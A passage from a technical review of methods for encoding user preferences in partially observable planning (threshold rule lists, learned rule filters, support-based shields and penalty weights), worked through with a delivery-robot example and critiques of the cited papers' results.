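They acknowledge a version of the problem in an appendix. If a rover's rules are to collect rocks that are likely to be safe, but its formal goal is only to reach the exit, the search will set the thresholds so that no rock is worth scanning or sampling. They attribute this to a mismatch between the goal and the rules, and leave detecting such mismatches to future work. But a preference that doesn't interfere with the goal hardly needs stating, so some conflict between the two is normal, and a planner that optimises only for the goal will use any freedom the rules leave it to favour the goal.

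Free thresholds work better when a violation also ruins the task. Suppose entering an occupied bedroom made the delivery fail, and a failed run cost the full horizon of H minutes. The expected costs would be 1.4 + 0.3H for the piece above 0.3, 5.1 + 0.06H for the middle piece and 9 for the lowest. With a horizon of 12, the planner would still enter at once. With a horizon of 30, it would listen and enter only after "quiet", and with a horizon of 100, it would always take the detour. How strongly the planner avoids occupied bedrooms therefore depends on the horizon, which the designer may have picked for computational convenience.

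The user can fix this more directly by bounding the thresholds. If T may be at most 0.1, the best remaining piece is the middle one, which gives 5.28 minutes with an occupant disturbed in 6% of runs. The search starts from a smaller range of thresholds, and the results about pieces and convergence still apply within it.

However, a bound can make the robot's behavior change abruptly. The belief after "quiet" is 0.097, so lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.09 would raise the average delivery time from 5.28 minutes to 9. A drop in hearing accuracy from 80% to 79% would have the same effect, because "quiet" would then leave a 10.2% chance of occupancy and the robot would never enter. A user who picks 10% because it is a round number has no way of knowing how close it is to a value that changes the robot's behavior. When there are few enough pieces, the designer could show the user the delivery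 time and disturbance rate for each, and let the user choose between outcomes instead of probabilities.

### The four test problems

The cost that the planner minimises needs a correction before the results make sense. The printed formula leaves out runs that never reach the goal. Taken literally, a policy that reached the goal at step 5 in 1% of runs and otherwise failed would have an expected cost of 0.05, which would beat almost anything. But the model charges for every step before the goal, so a failed run should cost the full horizon H. The intended formula is therefore

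expected cost = Σₜ t · Pr(first arrival at step t) + H · Pr(no arrival by step H)

Bramblett and Srivastava evidently used this version in the experiments, because they note that the highest possible expected cost equals the horizon. Their results in the spaceship test also fit it. The best policy succeeded in 49.8% of runs and had an expected cost of 8.52. If the successful runs took 5 steps and the failed ones cost 12, the expected cost would be 0.498 × 5 + 0.502 × 12 = 8.51, whereas the printed formula would give about 2.5. The theory holds under either formula, since both depend only on which leaves the agent reaches and how often.

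The tests all involve risk, and all have a horizon of 100 steps except Spaceship Repair. In Lane Merger, a car must change lanes before its own lane ends, without knowing the position or speed of another car. Under its rules, it merges if that is likely to be safe, slows down if the other car is likely to be close, and otherwise keeps its speed. In Graph Rock Sample, a rover must bring back a safe sample of each type of rock, and sampling a bad rock permanently breaks the rover. Its rules have separate thresholds for when a rock is safe enough to sample, when it is worth scanning, and how close the rover must be to scan it. In Store Visit, a robot unsure of its location must reach a bank and then a store while avoiding places that would disable it. In Spaceship Repair, a variant of the running example, the robot's repair station is 7 steps away and the ship's is 5 steps away. The sensors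 are 75% accurate for the robot and 55% accurate for the ship.

Bramblett and Srivastava compared their search with random thresholds and with Nelder-Mead and Particle Swarm, two standard methods for optimising a function from sampled values. Nelder-Mead moves a small cluster of trial points towards lower cost, while Particle Swarm moves each point in a group towards the best settings found so far. Both estimated the cost of each setting from 1,000 simulated runs. The table gives expected cost in steps, with the share of runs that reached the goal in brackets. Each figure is an average over ten repetitions.

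| Method | Lane Merger | Graph Rock Sample | Spaceship Repair | Store Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition Refinement Search | 4.39 (99.6%) | 18.19 (96.0%) | 8.52 (49.8%) | 19.81 (95.6%) |
| Nelder-Mead | 4.89 (98.9%) | 19.56 (94.0%) | 8.82 (52.7%) | 22.39 (92.4%) |
| Particle Swarm | 4.91 (99.0%) | 21.12 (91.3%) | 8.69 (52.0%) | 18.95 (96.6%) |
| Random thresholds | 22.10 (86.9%) | 60.91 (41.3%) | 9.97 (48.1%) | 56.64 (49.8%) |

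Performance depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. On the three longer problems, policies with random thresholds had roughly three to five times the cost of those with optimised thresholds, and on two of these problems they reached the goal about half as often. All of these policies count as fully compliant, which again suggests that the list alone does little to determine how well a policy performs.

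Partition Refinement Search's lead over the other optimisers is smaller. According to the text, it always found the best policy, but in the table Particle Swarm is slightly ahead on Store Visit, by less than the variation between repetitions. Its clearer advantage is reliability. On Lane Merger, its results had a standard deviation of 0.04 steps across repetitions, against 0.65 for Nelder-Mead and 0.56 for Particle Swarm. It also needed only 30 seconds to 5 minutes, depending on the problem. The table compares all the methods after the same solving time, although the experiments gave Nelder-Mead and Particle Swarm up to an hour.

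The oddest result came from Spaceship Repair, where, according to the text, solutions from both rival methods had a 7.73% higher expected cost but an 18.31% higher rate of reaching the goal. The table shows smaller gaps in the same direction, with costs 2% to 4% higher and success rates 2 to 3 percentage points higher. Bramblett and Srivastava suggest that low cost and a high success rate conflict in this problem, and that their search is better at minimising the cost it was given. That seems right, but the cost function may not reflect what the user wanted. A run that succeeds at step 5 saves only 7 steps compared with one that fails, so a quick guess can have a lower expected cost than a slower, better-informed choice. Someone who needs the communication channel repaired would probably prefer the rival methods' policies.

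The winning policy's cost of 8.52 and success rate near one half suggest that the agent walks straight to the ship's station, 5 steps away, and succeeds whenever the ship is broken. The agent can do this regardless of what the sensors report only if "high likelihood" means at least 98.8% for the robot and less than 31% for the ship. If this reading is correct, the best compliant policy nearly always risks a repair on the ship, although the user had said that they would rather risk one on the robot.

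### Writing the rules, or learning them

Bramblett and Srivastava list several limits of the framework. It needs the exact belief, which takes so much computation in large problems that planners approximate it with a sample of possible states. An approximate belief can fall on the wrong side of a threshold. If the delivery robot represented its belief by 1,000 independent samples, then after hearing "quiet" it would estimate occupancy at 10% or more in over a third of cases, although the true figure is 9.7%. The framework assigns exactly one action to each belief, so a user cannot permit several actions and leave the choice to the planner. The rules cannot express requirements that extend over time unless the designer adds the relevant history to the state. Bramblett and Srivastava expect that controllers with a finite memory would remove this last restriction without invalidating the theory.

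They also want methods that help users express their requirements. They present the framework as accessible to non-experts, but the full list for Store Visit needs three thresholds, loops over every bank and store, and a separate rule for each direction of travel. Their experiments tested the optimiser but not whether ordinary users could write such a list.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) reduces the work by fitting rules to records of past behaviour. The planner, POMCP, picks each action by simulating many possible futures from the current belief. It can handle large problems, but it sometimes misjudges a risk when it runs too few simulations, and it never produces a full policy that an engineer could inspect. An expert therefore supplies a rule template with free thresholds. In the tiger problem, the template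 has the agent open a door when the treasure is behind it with probability at least x, and listen when neither side is likely enough. The expert can add firm requirements, here that x must exceed 0.9 and that the two doors must have equal thresholds.

A solver then fits the thresholds to recorded runs. The rule for an action should hold at the beliefs where the planner took that action and fail at the other recorded beliefs. The solver meets this condition for as many recorded decisions as it can, but it must always satisfy the expert's requirements. During later runs, a filter removes actions that the fitted rules do not support at the current belief, and the planner chooses among the rest. If none remain, the agent takes a default safe action, such as listening. Mazzi and colleagues call this filter a shield, although it checks only the current belief and not what the action could lead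 to later.

To test the filter, they gave the planner a wrong value for a parameter that controls how much it explores. With the worst value, the planner's average return on the tiger problem fell from 3.70 to −4.17. The filter brought it back to 3.70, even though the solver had fitted the rules to runs that contained the errors. In a second task, a robot had to drive fast along a path without hitting obstacles. With the parameter set correctly, the filter raised the average return from 24.7 to 26.0 by changing 7 of about 3,500 decisions. With the worst setting, the improvement was not statistically significant. The only rule covered driving at top speed, but the planner also made mistakes at lower speeds.

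The filter also accepts a belief that breaks a rule if it is close enough to one that satisfies the rule, because the template only approximates good behaviour. Mazzi and colleagues give the example of a rule that permits high speed when the risk of collision is below 5%. They say a risk of 5.2% might be acceptable, but 40% should not be. The tolerance in their tests is wider than this example suggests, and would raise a 5% limit to nearly 13% for a belief about a single yes-or-no question. That may be fine for correcting a planner's occasional errors, but it would be a poor way to enforce a limit that a user meant literally.

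Fitted thresholds describe what the planner already tends to do, whereas Bramblett and Srivastava choose thresholds for how quickly they lead to the goal. Neither procedure determines what the user meant by "likely". In the tiger experiment, the expert specified this with a requirement of 0.9, which also prevented the solver from fitting an overly risky threshold to a reckless planner's behavior.

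*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020), an earlier paper from the same line of research, used fitted rules only to flag odd decisions after they were made. Later work has automated more of the rule writing. In *Learning logic specifications for soft policy guidance in POMCP*, Mazzi, Meli and colleagues (2023) used inductive logic programming to learn the rules from recorded beliefs and actions. The designer supplies background knowledge, a space of possible rules and examples from past runs, and the program searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples (*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, 2025). In *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2025) used such rules to guide POMCP and two other planners on a rock-sampling task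 and a version of Pac-Man. The learned rules did better than neural networks and about as well as the best hand-written guidance, and they still worked on maps larger than those in the training runs.

The 2023 rules bias the planner towards promising actions but do not forbid the others. The planner can still choose a different action when that action does better in its simulations, which protects the agent from a bad rule. It also means that a user has no guarantee that the agent will follow the rules.

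## Blocking actions that could lead to a forbidden state

A shield enforces the user's constraints but still lets the agent choose among actions, whereas an agent can break rules that only bias its planner, and a binding rule list dictates its every action. The user names the states that must never occur. Before the agent starts, a program works out the situations from which the agent can still be certain of avoiding those states. At each step, the shield removes any action that might take the agent out of those situations, and the agent chooses among the rest to serve its goal. Unlike the filter of Mazzi and colleagues, a shield in this stricter sense accounts for everything that could follow an action.

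### Why only the possible states matter

Carr and colleagues call their strict standard a reach-avoid requirement. Under it, a winning policy is certain to stay out of one set of hidden states (AVOID) and to reach another (REACH). For the delivery robot, AVOID contains the state where the robot is in the bedroom while someone is inside, and REACH contains the state where it has delivered the parcel. An avoid requirement drops the REACH condition, so a robot that never leaves the hall satisfies the requirement.

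Whether a winning policy exists depends only on the belief support, and the proof is short. Take any policy that chooses actions from its record of past actions and observations. Let q(s) be the probability that it ever enters AVOID if the true starting state is s. Starting from belief b, the probability of entering AVOID is

Σₛ b(s) · q(s)

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if q(s) = 0 for every state in the support. Changing the probabilities within the support leaves the sum at zero. The probability of reaching the goal is also a weighted average, and it equals one only if every probability with a positive weight equals one. A policy that wins from one belief therefore wins from every belief with the same support or a subset of it.

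At any threshold above zero, the probabilities assigned to the possible states would matter. With a 5% limit on the chance of disturbing someone, for example, a robot could enter the bedroom immediately if the room were 4% likely to be occupied, but not if it were 6% likely.

The agent can update the support without knowing any probabilities. After the agent takes action a and observes o, the new support contains every state that a could have reached from a state in the old support and that could have produced o. A winning region is a set of supports from which winning policies exist, and the maximal winning region contains all such supports. At support B, the shield allows an action if the next support will also be in the winning region whatever the agent observes. This gives a permissive policy, which assigns each support a set of actions instead of a single action.

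### A winning region worked out by hand

In a variant of the delivery example, the bedroom lies at the end of a corridor so narrow that the robot cannot turn or reverse. From the hall, the robot can drive into the corridor, take the detour or check a camera that looks into the bedroom. If the room is empty, the camera reports "clear" in 80% of checks and "unsure" in the rest. It always reports "unsure" if someone is inside. The robot always knows its location, so its support combines that location with "empty", "occupied" or both.

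The calculation starts with all the supports and strikes out the losing ones.

1. The robot is in the bedroom and an occupant is possible. This support contains a forbidden state, so strike it out.
2. The robot is in the corridor and an occupant is possible. Its only action is to drive on into the bedroom, which leads to the support struck out in step 1. Strike out this support as well.
3. The robot is in the hall and an occupant is possible. Driving into the corridor leads to the support struck out in step 2, so the shield blocks that action. The camera and the detour remain, so the support stays.

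Nothing more needs to be removed, and the robot can deliver the parcel from every remaining support. The permissive policy is as follows.

| Robot's location | Occupant possible | Room certainly empty |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Camera, detour | Camera, detour, corridor |
| Corridor | Outside the winning region | Drive on |
| Bedroom | Outside the winning region | Drive on |

The shield blocks the robot from driving into the corridor, even though this disturbs nobody, because the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation afterwards. Forbidding one state in the bedroom can therefore also rule out an earlier action in the hall.

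Prohibitions that spread in this way predate shields. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that ten members of a research group used in the second half of 2000 for chores such as rescheduling meetings and ordering lunch. Users could forbid certain states, or certain actions in certain states. Some barred their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some made them ask before acting. The assistant's probability of reaching a forbidden state had to be zero. If the prohibitions ruled out every action in a state, that state became forbidden too, and so did any action that might lead to it. The assistants planned with fully observed MDPs, so these prohibitions were computed over states rather than supports. Scerri and colleagues offered the constraints because users knew things about themselves that the designers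 did not, but probably could not express them as rewards and transition probabilities.

Suppose building work closes the detour. When the robot is in the hall and someone may be inside, its only remaining action is to check the camera. It can satisfy an avoid requirement by checking forever, but not a reach-avoid requirement, because if someone is inside, the camera will never report "clear" and the parcel will never arrive. The support is therefore losing, meaning that no policy is certain to deliver the parcel and disturb nobody.

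This case is easy to get wrong if the planner considers only the supports. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, describe a reduction to a fully observed model whose states are the supports. In that model the robot seems certain to succeed, because "clear" has a positive probability at every check and the robot can check as often as it likes. But the model leaves out the fact that "clear" has no chance at all if the room is occupied. The paper's main algorithm avoids the mistake by requiring a path to the goal from every hidden state the agent might be in. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) similarly concludes that the supports alone are not enough for richer requirements written in temporal logic, such as visiting a place again and again, and that the planner has to verify that every underlying state is winning.

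### What the agent may still choose

With a shield, the user only has to say what must never happen, whereas the rule lists of Bramblett and Srivastava require the user to say what the robot should do at every belief. In the hall, the robot decides for itself whether checking the camera is worth the time.

A shield also removes the robot's incentive under the 50% rule to switch off a free monitor. Evidence about the room can only shrink the robot's support. Junges and colleagues show that every smaller support contained in a winning support is also winning, and that an action has no additional possible outcomes from the smaller support. Every action the shield allowed before the robot looked is therefore still allowed afterwards. The robot can always act as though it had learned nothing, an option the 50% rule took away.

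### What the shield guarantees, and what the designer must know

Carr and colleagues prove that, for an avoid requirement, every policy that keeps to the shield is winning. The guarantee covers the hidden state in every run, so the delivery robot never enters an occupied bedroom, provided that the model includes everything that can happen. This holds even for an untrained agent that picks allowed actions at random, which makes shields attractive for agents that learn by trial and error.

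The guarantee does not ensure that the agent makes progress. The definition of an avoid shield even allows it to block every action, which would leave the agent stuck. Junges and colleagues rule this out by requiring the region to be deadlock-free, meaning that every support in it has at least one action certain to keep the agent's support in the region.

Under a reach-avoid requirement, the robot could stay inside the region and still never deliver, because it could stand in the hall and check the camera forever. The theorem therefore covers only fair policies, which take every allowed action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. A policy that gives each allowed action a positive probability is fair, and a robot following it would eventually take the detour. An optimised policy is usually not fair, since it keeps choosing the highest-rated action. But if the objective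 penalises every minute, any policy with a finite expected delivery time delivers with probability one, because a positive chance of never arriving would make the expected time infinite.

Neither guarantee depends on transition probabilities. A reach-avoid shield needs a model with exactly the real transitions, but an avoid shield also works if the model has extra ones. A missing transition could take the robot to a state the shield doesn't account for, while an extra one can only make an avoid shield block more actions than necessary. (The paper's sentence introducing the theorem on avoid shields reverses the condition on the model's transitions, but the formal definition is correct.)

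Transitions that exist in the model but not in reality can also harm a reach-avoid shield. If the floor plan shows a door that has since been bricked up, the shield may treat it as usable and let the robot into a room with no other way to the goal.

Both theorems assume the observation function is correct, and an error in it can be just as serious. If the model wrongly ruled out hearing "quiet" at the door of an occupied room, the robot would drop "occupied" from its support after the first "quiet" and go in.

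Carr and colleagues tested shields on six simulated tasks, most of which involve moving through a grid among obstacles or other robots. Without a shield, a learning agent violated the requirement in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 episodes during training, and 1,023 times afterwards. With the shield, there were no violations. This shows that the software works as the theorem predicts, but the simulator and the shield used the same transitions, so the experiment could not show how often a designer would specify them correctly. Giving the agent its belief support without blocking any actions did not prevent violations, because the support describes only where the agent may be, not where an action may take it.

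They also consider cases in which a violation is "unfortunate but not safety-critical", such as waking someone up. For these cases, they suggest training the agent with a shield and then phasing the shield out. When they reduced the shield's influence gradually, the agent committed 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards. When they switched the shield off all at once, it committed 1,867 during training and 502 afterwards.

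### The delivery robot behind a shield

In the original delivery example, the robot has no camera, and its hearing can never rule out an occupant. "Occupied" therefore stays in the support of its belief, and the shield always blocks the bedroom. The robot may still listen, but this cannot change what it is allowed to do, so the best shielded policy is to start the 8-minute detour immediately.

Whether a shield blocks an action depends on which sensor errors are possible, however rare they are. Even if the robot's hearing were 99.9% accurate, hearing "quiet" would leave about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an occupant, and the shield would still block the bedroom. The camera fails to recognise one empty room in five, but "clear" rules out an occupant. If the robot can check the camera once, for 1 minute, it sees "clear" in 56% of runs and delivers in 3 minutes. In the other 44%, it takes the detour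 and needs 9 minutes. The average is 5.64 minutes, and the robot never disturbs anyone.

This can make a shield useless in practice. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares support-based shields with filters that use probabilities. In its TaxiNet test, a neural network estimates an aircraft's position on the ground from camera images. No support was winning in that test, but the filters that used probabilities still found useful actions that were acceptably safe. In a second test, with a robot among obstacles, the support-based shield left the agent stuck almost all the time. In a pursuit task called Evade, Carr and colleagues found that their shield blocked moves with a very low probability of collision, which an unshielded agent could usually make without harm.

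The designer also has to decide which events to treat as impossible. No real camera has an error rate of exactly zero. If the designer allowed for every conceivable event, including a guest asleep somewhere along the detour, no route would be certain to be safe and the robot could never deliver anything. The guarantee therefore covers only the events the designer chose to include. Ruling an event out is easy to defend when a wall or locked door prevents it, but harder when it is a sensor error that is merely rare.

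### Computing the winning region

Striking out supports by hand works for a house with a few states, but n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports. How many arise depends on how many states look alike to the agent. One grid with 65 states and four observations has 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, according to Junges and colleagues. A much larger problem, with 8,108 states and over 4,000 observations, has fewer supports, at 4.4 × 10¹¹.

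Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, as Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies (2015) report in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*. This means that an exponential-time algorithm exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Deciding whether some policy has any chance of reaching the goal is much easier. The answer depends on whether a path exists in a graph, as *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) points out.

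Deciding whether a policy can meet a user's requirement is harder in general when the user accepts a tiny risk than when the user accepts none. When runs have no time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 90%, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that even approximating the answer is undecidable. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) adds that it is also undecidable whether policies can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one.

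To make the problem manageable, Chatterjee and colleagues search for policies with little or no memory. For a policy that reacts only to the current observation, they write the search as a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a set of conditions on yes-or-no variables. The variables represent which actions the policy may take after each observation, which states it can reach, and which states have a path of a given length to the goal. The conditions are that the policy takes at least one action after every observation, that it can reach no forbidden state, and that every state it can reach has a path to the goal. This problem is NP-complete, but general-purpose SAT solvers are often fast on such problems.

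Some winning policies need memory. Junges and colleagues use a small maze in which three passages lead south from a corridor, one at each end and one in the middle. The middle passage ends at the goal and the outer two end in forbidden cells. The cells halfway down the three passages look the same. A robot that starts halfway down an outer passage has to go north, but when it reaches the halfway cell in the middle passage it has to go south. No policy that reacts only to the current observation can do both.

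Their method solves this in stages. The solver first finds a memoryless policy that wins from the two ends of the top corridor. The program then adds a new action, "follow that policy from here", and searches again. From the outer passages, the robot can now go north and then follow the known policy. Each round adds supports to the region, and the search stops when the solver finds no more. It can stop before finding every winning support. The shield then blocks more actions than necessary but remains safe.

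On a laptop, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem, the method finished all 12 test problems. The largest had 13,021 states and took 745 seconds. Another had only 816 states but 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports, and took 753 seconds. A standard model checker working directly on the supports finished only 3 of the 12. Stopping at the first winning policy is quicker but leaves the agent much less freedom. In one problem, the method found a first policy in 10 seconds, with a region of about 370,000 supports. After 167 seconds, the region contained 1.1 × 10¹⁵ supports.

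### Splitting the problem into parts

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines shields with POMCP, the planner that simulates many possible futures before each step. One version applies the shield only to the next step. The other also applies it to the simulated futures, so that the planner does not rate an action highly for rewards that come from breaking the rules later. The second version generally earned higher returns.

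POMCP represents the belief by a sample of possible states, called particles, and these shields check the particles. Sheng and colleagues warn that the sample may miss an unsafe state. Their tests started with 10,000 particles. With that many independent samples, a state of probability 1 in 10,000 is absent 37% of the time, and the shield would then treat it as impossible. An agent avoids this risk if it updates the support directly from the list of possible transitions, as Carr and colleagues propose.

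To handle larger problems, Sheng and colleagues divide a grid into rooms. They first compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal. The places where the robot can safely enter that room become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the calculation continues outwards. This factored method solved problems with up to 1.2 million states. Computing a single region for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine problems, the smallest of which had 1,081 states. None of the shielded agents entered an unsafe state in ten runs of each problem.

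Dividing the calculation by room can rule out some safe behaviour. In one example, the robot's moves sometimes overshoot, and it may land on a cell just inside the second room from which every way forward risks a collision. It can back into the first room and try again until a move carries it past that cell, which eventually happens with probability one. The whole-model calculation therefore counts that cell and the cells in the first room as winning. The room-by-room calculation never adds them, because it starts with neither and can add each only if the other is already winning.

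Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, also divide the model into parts, but compute a separate shield for each part in parallel. They include in each part the neighbouring states the agent could enter next, and treat these states as end points. During a run, the agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it. Their proof covers avoid requirements. For reach-avoid requirements, they describe a procedure and report no violations in their tests.

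The paper claims that the method handles problems two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but the sizes it lists show a smaller gain. In a task where the agent must intercept a robot, the largest solved problem grew about fivefold, from 9,690 states to 49,235. The gains in the other three tasks were smaller wherever the paper gives a state count. It gives none for the largest Evade problem because the calculation for the whole model ran out of time. The reduction in time is clearer, with the calculation for one 257-state grid taking 1,504 seconds in parts and 6,314 as a whole. That grid also took longer than an Evade problem with 10,368 states, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty.

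| Method | Largest problem with a reported size | Time to compute the region |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model (Junges and colleagues) | 13,021 states | 745 seconds |
| Separate local shields (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu) | 49,235 states | 4,601 seconds |
| Room by room (Sheng and colleagues) | 1.2 million states | Less than one hour |

Both ways of dividing a problem require the designer to find a sensible division. This is easy for a grid with rooms or quadrants, but Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu leave automatic methods to future work. 1.2 million states is also few for a real house, where 21 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular door is open or a particular room is occupied, give more than two million.

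## Preferences as penalties in the objective

A shield keeps the delivery robot out of the bedroom no matter how small the chance that someone is inside. A penalty allows entry but adds w minutes to the objective each time the robot enters an occupied bedroom. The robot therefore stays out only when the expected penalty is greater than the time it would save by entering. This depends on w, how well the robot hears, and the length of the detour.

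### A penalty acts as a threshold on the belief

When the robot decides whether to enter, it doesn't know whether it will incur the penalty. The planner therefore multiplies the penalty by the probability of an occupant, b. Entering has an expected cost of 2 + b · w minutes, and the detour costs 8. If these are the only options, the robot enters when

b < 6 / w

The threshold is the gain from the risky action, here 6 minutes, divided by the weight. A weight of 20 minutes gives a threshold of 30%, and a weight of 60 gives 10%. The tiger problem's cut-off of 0.10 is the same kind of ratio.

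Listening first adds a third policy. The expected totals are 2 + 0.3w for entering at once, 5.28 + 0.06w for listening and entering only after "quiet", and 8 for the detour. The first two are equal at a weight of 13.7, and the last two at 45.3.

| Weight (minutes per violation) | Best policy | Expected time | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13.7 | Enter at once | 2 minutes | 30% |
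| 13.7 to 45.3 | Listen, enter if quiet | 5.28 minutes | 6% |
| Above 45.3 | Detour | 8 minutes | 0% |

A single weight also determines when the robot should look for more information. At a weight of 30, the robot enters at once if its prior probability of occupancy is below 11%, listens if it is between 11% and 40%, and otherwise takes the detour. This is close to the rule "enter below 10%, listen from 10% to 50%, otherwise take the detour", which the user had to write by hand.

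However, a penalty and a hard rule with the same threshold can lead to different behaviour, because only the penalty counts risk below the threshold. Under a hard limit of 10%, the robot listens and then enters after "quiet", because the 9.7% risk is within the limit and adds no penalty. A weight of 60 also puts the threshold at 10%, but entering at 9.7% then carries an expected penalty of 5.8 minutes, which cancels nearly all of the 6 minutes saved. The remaining gain doesn't justify the minute spent listening, so the robot takes the detour immediately.

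### What a penalty handles well

A penalty on actual disturbances gives the robot no reason to avoid free information, and it also lets the designer calculate what information is worth. At a weight of 20, entering at once and taking the detour both have an expected total of 8 minutes. Listening would reduce this to 5.48 if it took no time, so the robot should listen if doing so takes less than about 2.5 minutes. Perfect hearing would reduce the total to 3.8, and a designer could use the difference to decide whether a better microphone is worth buying.

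Penalties can also express how much a user minds each kind of disturbance. A user may mind waking a sleeper far more than interrupting a reader, so the designer can set weights of 60 and 10 respectively. If an occupant is equally likely to be either, and the robot hears both equally well, it behaves as it would with a single weight of 35, the average, and listens at the door. A shield has to treat the two disturbances alike or ignore one of them.

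When preferences conflict, the penalised problem still has a solution. Suppose the user also wants every delivery within 5 minutes. No policy can guarantee both this and an undisturbed occupant, so two hard constraints would leave the robot with nothing it may do. With penalties of 60 minutes for a disturbance and 10 for a late delivery, the expected totals are 20 for entering at once, 12.68 for listening first and 18 for the detour, so the robot listens. But without the deadline, a weight of 60 would have sent it round the detour. The second preference has raised the disturbance rate from zero to 6%, and a user who never sees these totals may not realise it. (A strict order of priority between the preferences would prevent this.)

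Standard planners and learning algorithms can both optimise a penalised objective. A planner needs only the model, but an agent that learns by trial and error also needs a signal whenever it commits a violation. A simulator can supply this signal. In a real house, someone would have to report each disturbance, since the robot may not notice it. The agent also has to commit some violations before it can learn from the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives this as a reason for the agent to learn a model of its world and look for violations in simulated futures.

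### How large a penalty ensures compliance

Some users will not accept a trade-off, and want a weight large enough to rule out violations altogether. In a finite problem such a weight exists if at least one policy never violates the preference. With a fixed horizon and finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic policies. Let G be the amount by which the best policy for the goal alone outperforms the best compliant policy, and let n be the smallest expected number of violations among the policies that do violate the preference. A violating policy can gain at most G and must pay at least w · n. Compliance is therefore optimal whenever

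w > G / n

Allowing randomised policies does not change this.

For the delivery robot, G is 6 minutes and n is 0.06, so any weight above 100 is enough. The bound is loose because it combines the gain of the fastest policy with the violations of the most careful one. To find the exact limit, the designer divides each violating policy's gain over the best compliant policy by its expected violations and takes the largest result. Entering at once gives 6 / 0.3 = 20, and listening first gives 2.72 / 0.06 = 45.3.

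No penalty weight can enforce a constraint that no policy can satisfy. *The Weakest Link* (2026) makes this point for Markov decision processes with a limit on worst-case cost. As the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy satisfies the limit with probability one, provided that some policy can satisfy it with a finite expected return. Otherwise the value of every policy falls without bound, so the designer can at least tell that the limit is unattainable.

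The argument also holds only if n is above zero, a condition that can fail without a fixed horizon. Suppose listening took no time and the robot could repeat it indefinitely, with independent errors. By listening enough times, it could make the chance of disturbing someone arbitrarily small while its average time approached 3.8 minutes. Then, at any weight, some policy that occasionally disturbs an occupant would score better than the 8-minute detour.

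The form of the penalty also matters. If the penalty were w times the *square* of the expected number of violations, a robot could take the detour on most runs and enter at once with a small probability ε. This would save 6ε minutes on average and add a penalty of only w · (0.3ε)², which is smaller than the saving when ε is small enough. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the general result that smooth penalties such as squares typically match a hard constraint only as the weight grows without limit. A finite weight is enough only for certain penalties that have a kink where violations begin.

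Finally, the agent must maximise the penalised objective itself. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for choosing actions at random to encourage exploration. According to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), if there is no such bonus, a large enough penalty reproduces the constrained solution. With the bonus, raising the penalty can reduce the agent's unsafe behaviour below any chosen tolerance but cannot eliminate it.

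### Two bounds for agents that see the state

The designer of a large system cannot list every policy to find G and n. Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty from a few properties of the problem. They assume that the agent sees the state, that each action has a single possible outcome, and that once a violation has become inevitable, it occurs within H\* steps. A car travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is their example of an inevitable violation. After a violation the agent receives −C at every later step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount factor, the optimal policy avoids every avoidable violation when

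C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max

The proof compares the most an unsafe action can earn before the penalties start, r_max per step for H\* steps, with the least a safe action can lead to, r_min per step forever. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 10 steps, the penalty C has to exceed only about 0.11 per step, because it applies at every step after the delay.

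In tests on four simulated robots, where a violation usually meant falling over, an algorithm that used this penalty matched or exceeded the rewards of several other safe-learning methods with a fraction of their violations. Larger fixed penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. The tested program differs from the theory in two ways. It averages the predictions of a set of learned models, while the proof relies on the worst prediction, because using the worst one made the program too cautious. It also builds on an algorithm that rewards randomness.

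Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to actions with uncertain outcomes, which comes closer to the delivery problem. An action is safe if some way of continuing keeps the probability of a violation below p. After any other action, a violation must follow within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula works only if q · γ^H is greater than p, but according to the same appendix q cannot exceed p, so the formula as written never produces a usable penalty. It could work if there were a clear gap in risk between safe actions and the rest, but a sensor that is sometimes wrong can easily produce risks in between.

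Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow uncertain outcomes from the start. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, so a safe policy exists even when that probability cannot be zero. Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward

min { R_min , (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

for entering an unsafe state. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that is certain to finish. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. If choices make little difference to safety, C is small and the penalty has to be large. Taken literally, the definition makes C zero whenever two policies are equally safe, as they would be in a grid with two safe routes. The proof needs only the smallest difference above zero, which plays much the same role as n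 in the argument above.

They prove that any larger penalty makes the optimal policy safe. They also claim that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe, but this can't be right in general, since an agent whose quickest route is already safe needs no penalty. In their four-state example, a smaller penalty sometimes sufficed.

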